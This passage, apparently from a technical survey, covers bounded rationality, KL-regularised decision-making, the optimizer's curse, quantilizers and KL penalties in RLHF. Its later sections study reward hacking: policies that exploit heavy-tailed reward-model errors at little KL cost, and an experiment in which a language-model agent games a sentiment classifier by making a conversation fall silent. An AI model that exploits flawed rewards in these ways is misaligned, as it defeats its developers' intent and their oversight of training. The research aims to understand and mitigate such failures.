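$$P(x)=\frac{Q(x)\,e^{\alpha U(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x Q(x)\,e^{\alpha U(x)}$$

Its certainty equivalent is $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log Z$. The proof given for the imagined friend applies with α in place of β, because an agent choosing its own action also seeks the largest value.

The agent can use rejection sampling to follow this policy without computing $Z$. It draws an option from $Q$, accepts it with probability $e^{\alpha(U(x)-U^*)}$, and otherwise draws again. It never compares two options, so it can test many at once. The number of draws depends on how utility is distributed over the options, not on how many there are. In a simulation by Ortega and colleagues, the agent chose among a million policies whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. With that distribution, an agent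 with α = 10 inspects about 19 policies on average and achieves an average utility of 0.89. With α = 100, it inspects about 199 and achieves 0.99.

The sampler needs the value of $U^*$ before it searches. If the agent sets $U^*$ too low, it accepts every option above that level with certainty and stops favouring the best of them. If it sets $U^*$ too high, it wastes draws. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality and ε-Optimality* (Braun and Ortega, 2014) shows that the number of these draws then grows exponentially with α.

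### Three options

Suppose three options are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, the prior policy is uniform, and α = 2. The exponentials $e^{\alpha U}$ are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Dividing each by their sum gives choice probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

| α | Chance of choosing 0 | Chance of choosing 0.5 | Chance of choosing 1 | Expected utility | Certainty equivalent | Draws per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
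| 0 (limit) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 3.0 |
| ∞ (limit) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |

At α = 2, the sampler accepts the three options with probabilities 0.14, 0.37 and 1. On average it accepts half of its draws, so it needs two per decision. The policy's KL divergence from the prior is 0.27 nats. The objective subtracts 0.5 per nat, or 0.13 in total, which is the difference between the expected utility and the certainty equivalent.

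Ortega and Braun leave the prior out of $Z$ in one statement of this result. In this example, this omission would give a certainty equivalent of 1.20, although no option is worth more than 1. Their later formula includes the prior and is correct.

Braun and Ortega prove that with $M$ options and a uniform prior, the average utility is at most $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log M$ below the best. Here the bound is 0.55 and the actual shortfall is 0.21. The bound is loose for large problems. With a million options, it guarantees a shortfall of no more than 0.1 only if $\alpha$ is at least about 138.

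### What the cost leaves out

Random search motivates the free energy, but an agent that loses utility with each draw should not maximise it. Suppose each draw in the three-option example reduces utility by 0.1. The sampler with α = 2 gets an average utility of 0.79 from its choice and loses 0.20 to draws, for a net utility of 0.59. An agent that accepts only the best option needs three draws on average and has a net utility of 0.70, and no randomised acceptance rule does better. Accepting only the best option is Simon's satisficing with the acceptance level set at that option's utility.

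Many searches also have structure that an agent can use. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, contrast checking options one by one with repeatedly halving a sorted list. In a list of a million entries, halving finds the target in about 20 comparisons, which matches the task's KL divergence of 20 bits. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, splitting a decision into stages can lower the total cost but never raise it. KL divergence is the only function in this class for which splitting makes no difference. They suggest that it represents the part of the cost that no smarter strategy can remove. It would then be a lower bound on the cost of computing, and real agents' costs may be much higher.

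The divergence also does not measure how hard it is to evaluate an option. If an agent starts with equal probabilities for all ten digits and becomes certain of the last digit of 7 × 8, the divergence is 2.3 nats. It is the same for the last digit of the trillionth prime, which takes vastly more work to find. Ortega and colleagues assume that the agent can evaluate any option in a fixed number of steps, but in chess, evaluation is most of the problem. They acknowledge that nobody knows how their information cost relates to time and memory, the usual measures of computation in computer science.

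They also assume that a single number, α, can summarise every limit on the agent. But a device with little memory and plenty of time faces different choices from one with plenty of memory and little time. An agent may also be unable to represent the optimal policy, for instance if its policy has only a few adjustable parameters. Gottwald and Braun allow for such restrictions, but the formula for $P(x)$ then no longer holds in general.

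One of their results makes α more credible as a measure of resources. As α rises, the policy becomes less uncertain relative to the prior under every cost function they allow. So if two agents share a prior and a utility function, the one with the larger α has done more work under all of these cost functions, though how much more depends on which one is used.

### Bounded optimality, rational inattention and quantal response

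Bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed in the 1990s, starts from a machine with actual limits on time and memory. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program with the highest expected utility among all those its machine can run. The designer chooses the program, so the agent does not face the regress. The program need not randomise. But the best program depends on the machine and may be very hard to find.

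Rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, concerns how much an agent learns about the state of the world before it acts. It penalizes the mutual information between the state and the action, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Gottwald and Braun derive the same penalty from the free energy by letting the agent choose the best single prior policy for many situations. This prior is the average of the policies that the agent uses across those situations.

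An agent of this kind can ignore rare situations. Suppose the world is in one of two states, the more common of which has a 90% chance, and the agent earns 1 if its action matches the state and 0 otherwise. At α = 2, the best prior policy assigns zero probability to the action that matches the rarer state. The agent therefore always acts as if the common state held, processes no information about the state, and earns 0.9 on average. This behavior is incautious if the rare state is dangerous.

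Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, is a theory of games between players who make mistakes. Each player chooses better actions more often than worse ones and correctly anticipates the other players' errors. In its most common version, the choice probabilities follow the formula for $P(x)$ with a uniform prior. But the economist Daniel McFadden had shown in 1974 that the same probabilities arise without any penalty for computation if an agent adds a random term with a particular distribution to each utility and picks the option with the largest total. Such choices therefore don't show that the agent is limiting its computation.

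### From a noisy policy to a cautious one

On its own, limited computation makes the agent's choices noisy but not risk-averse. If the utilities in the free energy are expected utilities, the agent is just as likely to choose a sure 0.5 as an even chance of 0 or 1.

To be risk-sensitive, the agent has to apply a second inverse temperature, β, to outcomes. Braun and Ortega do this by treating the estimation of expected utilities as another search that requires computation, which they penalize with weight $1/\beta$. If we take this penalty literally, its weight must be positive, so β is positive too. The agent then seeks risk, overvaluing uncertain options as it would if it imagined a friend influencing the outcomes.

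Ortega and Braun instead use a positive value for the agent's own actions and a negative one for its expectations about the environment. The free energy allows either sign, so using a negative one requires a separate reason, such as distrust of the model. Gottwald and Braun's 2020 survey also separates these motives, listing McKelvey, Palfrey and Sims among those who model limited resources, and Hansen and Sargent among those who model limited precision.

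### The optimizer's curse

Limited computation can also make an agent's estimates noisy, which gives the agent a reason, independent of β, to distrust them. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) defines an option's true value as the one that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find; a real analysis can only estimate it. Even if each estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose value was overestimated.

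Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their numbers. Suppose all the options are equally good and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the better-looking of two options then appears 0.56 better than it is. With three options the excess is 0.85, and with ten it is 1.54. Considering more options therefore leads to more disappointment if the extra options have equally noisy estimates.

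The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the option that looks best is then more likely to be the best. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The original article gave 0.22 because of a faulty simulation. Errors that all the estimates share also matter less. If an oil company overestimates the oil in a field, every plan for developing that field looks too good, but the error does not favor one plan over another.

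Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. Suppose true values have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and an estimate $v$ has noise variance $s^2$. The posterior mean, which is the expected true value given the estimate, is then

$$\frac{v}{1+s^2}$$

An estimate of 2 with noise variance 1 shrinks to 1, and an estimate of 3 with noise variance 4 shrinks to 0.6. The agent should choose the first option, even though its original estimate was lower, because that estimate is more reliable. If all the estimates were equally noisy, the correction would shrink them by the same factor, so the agent would make the same choice but expect less from it.

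Preferring the reliable option is ordinary expected-utility maximization with a better estimate of the expectation, although it looks like risk aversion. Shrinkage pulls every estimate towards the prior mean, so it lowers an option's estimated value only if the original estimate was above that mean. For example, an estimate of −2 with noise variance 1 shrinks to −1, and an estimate of −3 with noise variance 4 shrinks to −0.6, so the agent prefers the second option even though its estimate is less reliable. A strongly risk-averse agent would avoid that option because its true value remains more uncertain.

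The correction removes the curse only if the prior is right, and Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. He proposes setting a required value and choosing the option whose estimate can be wrong by the most before it misses that value. In the earlier example with estimates of 2 and 3, if the agent needs at least 0, the first estimate can be wrong by 2 standard deviations and the second by 1.5, so the first option is safer. If the agent needs at least 1.5, the margins are 0.5 and 0.75, so the second is safer. Limited computation can therefore justify this kind of hedging only when the agent also lacks a prior it trusts.

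### Soft updates in reinforcement learning

The curse can build up in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from experience how good each action is. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent updates its estimate of an action's value using the highest estimate in the next state. That estimate tends to exceed the true value, and the updates pass the error back to earlier states.

*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) introduces G-learning, which replaces the best-looking estimate with the certainty equivalent from the free energy. The update averages over the prior policy's actions at α = 0, which is too pessimistic, and becomes Q-learning at infinite α, which is too optimistic. The value changes continuously in between, so some α gives an unbiased update. Nobody knows that α in advance, so Fox and colleagues raise α in proportion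 to the number of updates, making the agent rely more on its estimates as it gathers data.

Fox and colleagues tested G-learning on an 8 × 8 grid with walls, where random slides sometimes moved the agent off course. When the cost of each step was also noisy, G-learning beat Q-learning and four other methods on bias, average error and final policy quality across 100 runs. Updating towards a completely random policy also beat Q-learning at first, which shows how much early optimism harms Q-learning's performance. G-learning had one advantage in the comparison, because Fox and colleagues used five preliminary runs in each setting to choose how fast α should rise.

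Other remedies work on the estimates directly. Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, uses one set of estimates to choose an action and another to value it. In 2018 Scott Fujimoto, Herke van Hoof and David Meger proposed using the lower of two estimates in each update. With independent unit noise, the lower estimate falls 0.56 below the truth on average, so the agent lowers an action's value in proportion to the noise in its estimates. This is closer to real pessimism than shrinkage is, because it lowers the value of bad actions too.

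Fox and colleagues also found that an agent can be cautious without a negative β or noisy estimates. In their second test, the agent walked along a cliff, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 5 for a fall. Q-learning soon followed the edge, where occasional random exploratory moves sent it over. G-learning kept away from the edge early on. Ruling out the downward move near the edge takes the agent's policy further from its uniform prior, which adds an information cost. Further from the edge, the agent can act almost at random without harm.

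In a simplified version, suppose that one of two equally likely moves at the edge has no penalty and the other has a penalty of 5, while a detour has a penalty of 1 whatever the agent does. The agent takes the detour if α is below about 0.66 and walks along the edge if α is larger. An agent that takes the detour is cautious only because it cannot count on choosing the right move, since it treats its model of the cliff as correct.

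## Randomised choice as protection against an imagined adversary

An agent that runs out of time while searching chooses partly at random, with better options more likely than worse ones. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, proved that this policy is also optimal in a game against an adversary who changes the payoffs. The agent first commits to a policy $P$. The adversary knows $P$ but not which option the agent will draw from it, and lowers the payoff of each option $x$ by an amount $\Delta(x)$, which can be negative. This adversary changes only the payoffs, whereas the adversary behind a negative β changed only the probabilities.

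### From a KL penalty to an adversary

The proof uses convex duality, the fact that a convex function is the upper envelope of its tangent planes. KL divergence is convex in the policy, and each tangent plane corresponds to one set of payoff changes. With $Q$ as the prior policy, this gives

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\max_{\Delta}\left[\sum_x P(x)\Delta(x)-\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\sum_x Q(x)e^{\alpha\Delta(x)}-1\right)\right]$$

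To check it, set the derivative with respect to $\Delta(x)$ to zero. The maximum is where $P(x)=Q(x)e^{\alpha\Delta(x)}$, so

$$\Delta^*(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

At this point the term in round brackets is zero, because $P$ sums to 1, and what remains is the left side.

The free energy subtracts this divergence from expected utility, which turns the maximum into a minimum. An agent that maximises free energy therefore solves

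$$\max_P\min_{\Delta}\left[\sum_x P(x)\bigl(U(x)-\Delta(x)\bigr)+\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\sum_x Q(x)e^{\alpha\Delta(x)}-1\right)\right]$$

The last term penalises the adversary for lowering payoffs, and the penalty grows exponentially with the size of the reduction. With three equally likely options and α = 2, lowering one payoff by 0.35 adds a penalty of 0.17, and lowering it by 0.70 adds 0.51. Raising a payoff reduces the total penalty, but never by more than 0.17 per option, however large the raise.

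The formula for $\Delta^*$ shows where the adversary strikes. It lowers the payoffs of options that the agent picks more often than its prior policy would, and raises the others. For the options worth 0, 0.5 and 1, the agent's best policy at α = 2 leads to these changes:

| Original payoff | Chance of choosing it | Adversary's change | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | +0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | +0.15 | 0.65 |
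| 1 | 0.67 | −0.35 | 0.65 |

Every option now has the same net payoff, which is the certainty equivalent $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log Z$ from the free energy. Ortega and Lee prove that this always happens at the optimum. It follows from the tilted policy, for which $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$ equals $U(x)-\frac{1}{\alpha}\log Z$. Their version of the game leaves out the factor $1/\alpha$ and a constant. The omission does not affect the policy, but the game as written would give each option a net payoff of 1.00 here.

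The same indifference appears in Nash equilibria, where a player who mixes several actions must value them equally. Although all three options are worth 0.65, the agent needs these particular odds because the adversary would respond differently to any others. If the agent always took the option worth 1, the adversary would lower it by 0.55 and leave the agent with 0.45. If the agent chose uniformly, the adversary would change nothing, because the penalty for any change would outweigh the harm to the agent, and the agent would get 0.50.

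Randomising protects the agent only if the adversary fixes its changes before the agent draws. An adversary that waited for the draw could lower whichever option came up by 0.55 and raise the other two enough to offset the penalty for lowering it. Randomising would then be useless, and the agent should take the best option and accept 0.45.

Ortega and Lee conclude that agents who randomise are in effect protecting themselves against undesired outcomes. The proof shows only that an agent who hedges in this way and an agent who ran out of time have the same policy, so we cannot tell from their choices which of the two we are looking at.

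### Optimism and pessimism in one number

The value of 0.65 lies between 0.50, the average payoff under the prior policy, and 1, the best payoff. The same expression described an imagined friend when applied to outcomes but now describes an adversary, which looks like a contradiction.

In the formula, one player maximises over probabilities and the other minimises over payoffs. Whether 0.65 is too high or too low depends on whether the agent or chance controls the probabilities. If the agent does, the shift from $Q$ to $P$ is real. The agent earns 0.79 on average when nobody tampers with the payoffs, so 0.65 is a cautious valuation. If chance does, and $Q$ gives the true odds, the agent only imagines the shift. The average is then 0.50, so 0.65 is an overestimate. A positive inverse temperature therefore gives a cautious valuation of the agent's own actions and an optimistic one of events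 outside its control.

### Many steps, and the limits of the guarantee

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, extended the result to agents that act repeatedly. They replaced the adversary's price with a hard limit. In each state $s$, the adversary may use any changes that satisfy

$$\sum_x Q(x|s)\,e^{\alpha\Delta(x,s)}\le 1$$

For every change in this set, the policy's expected reward is at least its penalised objective calculated with the original rewards. In the three-option example, the tilted policy's expected reward is at least 0.65 under any allowed change.

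A smaller α widens the set of allowed changes. With three equally likely options, raising α from 2 to 10 lowers the most an allowed change can take from any one option from 0.55 to 0.11, and raises the guaranteed level from 0.65 to 0.89. An agent that wants protection against larger changes therefore has to accept a lower guaranteed level.

The guarantee covers only changes within the set, which excludes some ordinary ones. A change that lowers one payoff and raises no other always breaks the limit, because each unchanged option contributes its full prior probability to the sum. Suppose the option worth 1 is actually worth 0.65, while the other two are as expected. The sum is then 1.34, and the tilted policy averages 0.55, below the guarantee's floor of 0.65. The adversary in the table made the same cut, but it also had to improve the two options that the agent was neglecting.

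Brekelmans and colleagues illustrated this in a grid world where the agent gets +5 for reaching a pill and −1 for stepping in water. They trained agents with penalties of different strengths and computed the worst-case reward change for every move. Just before the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards the pill and raises the reward for moving towards the water. An agent trained with a strong penalty moves fairly randomly and can withstand large reward changes, although its objective has a lower value. With a weak penalty, the agent behaves almost deterministically and has little protection. They confirmed that the net values of the moves in each state were equal. The example shows how the agent's implicit adversary would change the rewards, but not whether real reward errors resemble those changes.

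Many algorithms add a bonus for entropy, or randomness, instead of a KL penalty. With a uniform prior policy, the two objectives differ only by a constant, so they lead to the same behaviour, but the constant does affect the guarantee. In 2021, Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine derived a robust set from the entropy version, whose limit lacks the factor $Q(x|s)$. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that this set excludes the original rewards. In the example, its worst case raises all three payoffs to 1.20, so the agent would be robust only to improvements. Under this version, stronger regularisation also seemed to make an agent less robust. Restoring the prior lowers the value from 1.20 to 0.65, puts the original rewards back in the set, and makes stronger regularisation more protective, as expected.

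In 2021, Hisham Husain, Kamil Ciosek and Ryota Tomioka proved a version of the same duality for any convex penalty. That same year, Esther Derman, Matthieu Geist and Shie Mannor started with a set of rewards that the designer wants to guard against and derived the regularisation penalty from it. Their set bounds the change to each action's reward separately. It has the same worst case as the set above, but it is smaller because it does not let a large rise in one reward offset a fall in another. They also considered changes in the environment's dynamics, which are a different problem from errors in its rewards.

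### Quantilizers

Assuming a different limit on the adversary leads to a different policy, the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution. The base distribution might be the actions a person would take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market whose utility function ignores the possibility of causing a crash. If people very rarely do the things that cause crashes, a quantilizer will rarely do them either.

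Taylor proved that a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% at most 100 times. This holds for any non-negative cost, including costs nobody thought of, because no action becomes more than 10 or 100 times likelier than it was under the base distribution. The post *when to use quantilization* also restates Taylor's result that quantilizing achieves the highest utility among all policies with a given cap on how many times likelier any action can become.

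We can write this as a game too. The adversary may attach a hidden cost to any option, as long as the average cost under the base distribution is at most $k$. It does best by putting the whole cost on the option whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. The agent's average loss is then $k$ times its largest probability ratio, and its best response is to quantilize. The next table compares four policies for the options worth 0, 0.5 and 1, with $k=0.2$ for the hidden cost and α = 2 for the KL adversary.

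| Policy | Average if nobody interferes | Worst case under the KL adversary | Worst case under a hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Tilted policy | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Even odds on the top two | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Always the best option | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The tilted policy does best against the KL adversary. Against the hidden cost, the quantilizer does best, and the tilted policy does slightly worse than not randomising at all. So "randomise to be safe" is poor advice until somebody has specified the danger. The quantilizer's adversary is a better description of an overlooked side effect that can only do harm, since that adversary never has to compensate the agent.

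The quantilizer needs a base distribution that is safe on average, because limiting the increase in risk to a factor of 10 gives little protection if ordinary behaviour is already dangerous. Taylor also found that quantilizers behave badly in repeated games. The factor also multiplies across steps, so if an agent picks separately from the top 10% at each of three steps, a harmful sequence of actions can become 1,000 times more likely.

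### Language models with a learned reward

The most prominent use of a KL penalty is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect human judgements of a language model's responses and train a reward model to predict them. They then train the language model to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty for KL divergence from the model they started with. The starting model is the prior policy $Q$, and the coefficient of the penalty is $1/\alpha$.

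The optimum is again the tilted distribution, with the reward in place of utility. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it with a Lagrange multiplier. Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), interpret it as a posterior, where the starting model is the prior and the evidence is the assumption that the response is good.

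The adversarial interpretation concerns errors in the reward model. Training searches for the responses that score highest, including those that score highly by mistake. This is the optimizer's curse on a large scale, and it gives unintended errors much the same effect as errors chosen by an adversary.

Let $V$ be a response's true value, $X$ the reward model's error, and $U=V+X$ the reward it assigns. The error then plays the part of $\Delta$. If the average of $e^{\alpha X}$ over the starting model's responses is at most 1, the trained model's true average value is at least its penalised score. For other errors we have to deduct

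$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\sum_y Q(y)\,e^{\alpha X(y)}$$

from the guarantee, where $y$ runs over responses. For a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the deduction is $\alpha\sigma^2/2$. A developer who trusts the reward model less should therefore use a smaller α, which means a larger penalty.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The deduction is infinite for every positive α if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can then fail completely. For any heavy-tailed reward, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. If the true value is light-tailed, its average under these policies can stay close to its average under the starting model.

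A model can raise its average reward with little penalty by very occasionally producing an absurdly overrated response. For a given gain in average reward, the penalty is smaller when the error is more extreme. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a response a reward of 10,000, and the starting model produces it once in 100 million times. Raising its frequency to one in 1,000 adds 10 to the average reward and only about 0.01 nats of KL divergence. If another response has a mistaken reward of a million and a starting probability of one in a trillion, producing it once in 100,000 times also adds 10 to the average reward, but less than 0.0002 nats.

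The result is much better when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the true value without limit. This is because the tilt $e^{\alpha(V+X)}$ factors into $e^{\alpha V}$ and $e^{\alpha X}$. When $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of $V$, so training selects for true value as effectively as if there were no error.

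They then examined two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. On 16,000 responses from a chat model, the larger model's rewards looked approximately normally distributed. Its rewards for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched directly for strings with high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats, and this would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

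These two reward models gave no sign of the catastrophic case, but both are small, and light-tailed rewards do not strictly imply light-tailed errors. The assumption that errors are independent of true value is harder to defend. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that a model's true performance starts to fall when training takes it too far from its starting point. If errors were light-tailed and independent of true value, an optimal policy would not show that decline. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked with imperfect rewards. They add that a bounded reward function would rule out the catastrophic case.

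### Replacing the KL penalty

One response is to penalise large probability ratios more heavily. The chi-squared divergence does this by averaging the ratio itself, where KL divergence averages its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}-1\right)$$

The divergence is about 100 for both of the overrated responses above, so a rarer and more extreme error no longer takes less divergence to exploit.

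Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a guarantee for this penalty. They assume that the reward the agent optimises has a correlation $r$ with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy, the true improvement is at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{improvement in the optimised reward}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

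The underlying adversary can choose any error with a given variance, whereas the KL adversary must keep the average exponential of the error within a limit. A designer is more likely to be able to estimate a correlation than an average exponential, because rare responses can dominate that average. The bound also indicates how strong the penalty should be, and weaker correlations require stronger penalties.

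Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the states and actions that the agent visits, which they call its occupancy measure, whereas RLHF penalises differences in the choice of action within each state. In a simulator of insulin treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step acts almost identically to the starting policy, but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

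They tested the penalties in five environments, with five runs for each setting. The true rewards for two of them were as follows, where higher is better:

| Training | Insulin treatment (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions visited | −48.9 | equivalent to KL on actions |
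| Chi-squared on states and actions visited | −47.6 | equivalent to chi-squared on actions |

Having some penalty matters most, and in the insulin simulator the choice of what to penalise also matters a great deal. The choice between chi-squared and KL matters much less. For the language model, the two differ by 0.13, while the standard deviation across the KL runs is 0.27. The chi-squared runs were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07. In a pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on visited states gave the best result, −10.24, compared with −10.68 for chi-squared. Chi-squared did clearly better only in a small grid world, where penalising visited states and actions gave 9.17 with chi-squared and 6.86 with KL.

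The comparison also gave each method the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a developer would not have. In the language-model test, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The case for chi-squared therefore rests more on its guarantee than on these scores. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds a worst-case method on the same correlation condition.

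### When the reference policy is an imitation

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent can safely stay close to its prior policy. But a language model's prior policy only imitates the people who wrote its training data. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can undermine the penalty for departing from the prior policy, even when the penalty works exactly as intended.

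Suppose a trusted person would never take some action, but an imitator trained on limited data assigns it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person. Training the imitator makes the person's divergence from the imitator small, and the KL penalty keeps the policy's divergence from the imitator small. Even together, these do not limit the policy's divergence from the person, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality.

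Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours those with short programs. For each explanation of how people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and then predicts whatever behaviour maximises the agent's reward. Data from before the event fit both equally well, so the second has a lower weight only because its program is longer. The agent can therefore follow the second explanation while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator below a bound that depends on the extra length. If the switch takes 20 extra bits, the bound is about 14 nats for the agent's whole lifetime. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

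The imitator in this theorem is impossible to build, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent played a teacher, and its reward was how positive an automatic classifier rated a student's replies. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune, because the agent either ignored it or failed to learn, so the researchers instead gave the agent a strict KL budget for each conversation.

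With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget early on to establish a pattern of saying nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the classifier scored as neutral, and staying silent took almost no further divergence. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same pattern but could not fully enforce it. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model to the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7%.

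Ten nats correspond to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from the model imitating it. The experiment covers only three agents at each budget and does not confirm the whole theorem. In the theory, behaviour is simple because it scores well, but the silence, though it was simple and scored well, was not simple for that reason. The experiment does show that a total budget can be more informative than an average per token, since longer conversations with the same 20-nat budget had a lower average divergence per token but more silence.

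Changing the divergence would not solve this problem by itself. Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation distance, another common measure of how much two distributions differ, is worse than limiting KL, because only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely, even when the reference policy is perfect.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the agent uses the remainder to ask for help. If the true model of the person is in the set, any policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the person. The agent is then hedging against its ignorance of the reference policy as well as errors in the reward. They had no tractable way to build such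 an imitator, so they could not test it.

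## Environments that help, ignore or oppose the agent

In each game so far, only one side chose the probabilities. Either the adversary shifted them after the agent had settled on an action, or the agent moved away from its prior policy and the adversary could change only the payoffs. Ortega and Legg let both sides choose their probabilities at the same time, each within its own limit, and allow the environment to help the agent as well as oppose it.

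Ortega and Legg define an environment as friendly or adversarial by how it reacts to the agent's private strategy, meaning the probabilities from which the agent draws its action. Most environments react to the action itself, as a lamp does to a switch, and this doesn't make them friendly or hostile. A goalkeeper who has studied a striker's old penalties can react to her strategy. He knows that she shoots left seven times in ten, though not where the next shot will go, so he can lean left before she kicks. In Ortega and Legg's description, a reactive environment has privileged information of this kind, from past experience or from spying. A foe uses it against the agent and a friend uses it to help, while an indifferent environment behaves the same way whatever the agent's strategy is.

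### One objective for both players

The agent draws an action $x$ from its strategy $P(x)$, and the environment independently draws a move $y$ from $P(y)$. Each also has a prior strategy, $Q(x)$ or $Q(y)$, which it follows if it cannot react to the other. Let $D_x$ be the KL divergence of the agent's strategy from its prior, and $D_y$ the same for the environment. The objective is

$$J=\sum_{x,y}P(x)P(y)U(x,y)-\frac{D_x}{\alpha}-\frac{D_y}{\beta}$$

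The agent maximizes $J$. The environment also maximizes $J$ if β is positive, but minimizes it if β is negative. A negative β also makes the last term positive, so that term is the adversary's penalty from the earlier games.

Given the other side's strategy, each player's best response is its own prior, tilted by average utility:

$$P(x)\propto Q(x)\,e^{\alpha\sum_y P(y)U(x,y)},\qquad P(y)\propto Q(y)\,e^{\beta\sum_x P(x)U(x,y)}$$

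An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Ortega and Legg prove that one always exists. The two formulas continuously map any pair of strategies to another pair, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a pair that the formulas leave unchanged. At that point, all the options a player uses have the same net payoff. This holds for both players, whereas in Ortega and Lee's game it held for only one.

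If β is negative, $J$ is concave in the agent's strategy and convex in the environment's. The minimax theorem then applies, so the optimal value of $J$ is the same whichever side commits first. Because the KL terms are strictly convex, the equilibrium is also unique. If β is positive, $J$ is concave in each strategy separately but not always in both together, so a game with a friendly environment can have several equilibria.

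Ordinary gradient steps on $J$ turned out to be numerically brittle, especially for α and β near zero. Ortega and Legg instead move each player's log-probabilities $L$ a small fraction η of the way towards the best response at every step:

$$L_{t+1}(x)=(1-\eta)L_t(x)+\eta\Bigl(\log Q(x)+\alpha\sum_y P_t(y)U(x,y)\Bigr)$$

Exponentiating and normalising $L$ gives the agent's new strategy. The same kind of step, using β and the agent's new strategy, then updates the environment's strategy. The two steps repeat until neither strategy changes.

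### Two-armed bandits

A bandit is a slot machine with several arms whose payoffs the player has to discover. In each round, Ortega and Legg's two-armed bandit secretly places a reward of 1 behind one arm, and the agent gets the reward if it pulls that arm. Their four bandits all have a prior of 0.4 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2, and differ only in β.

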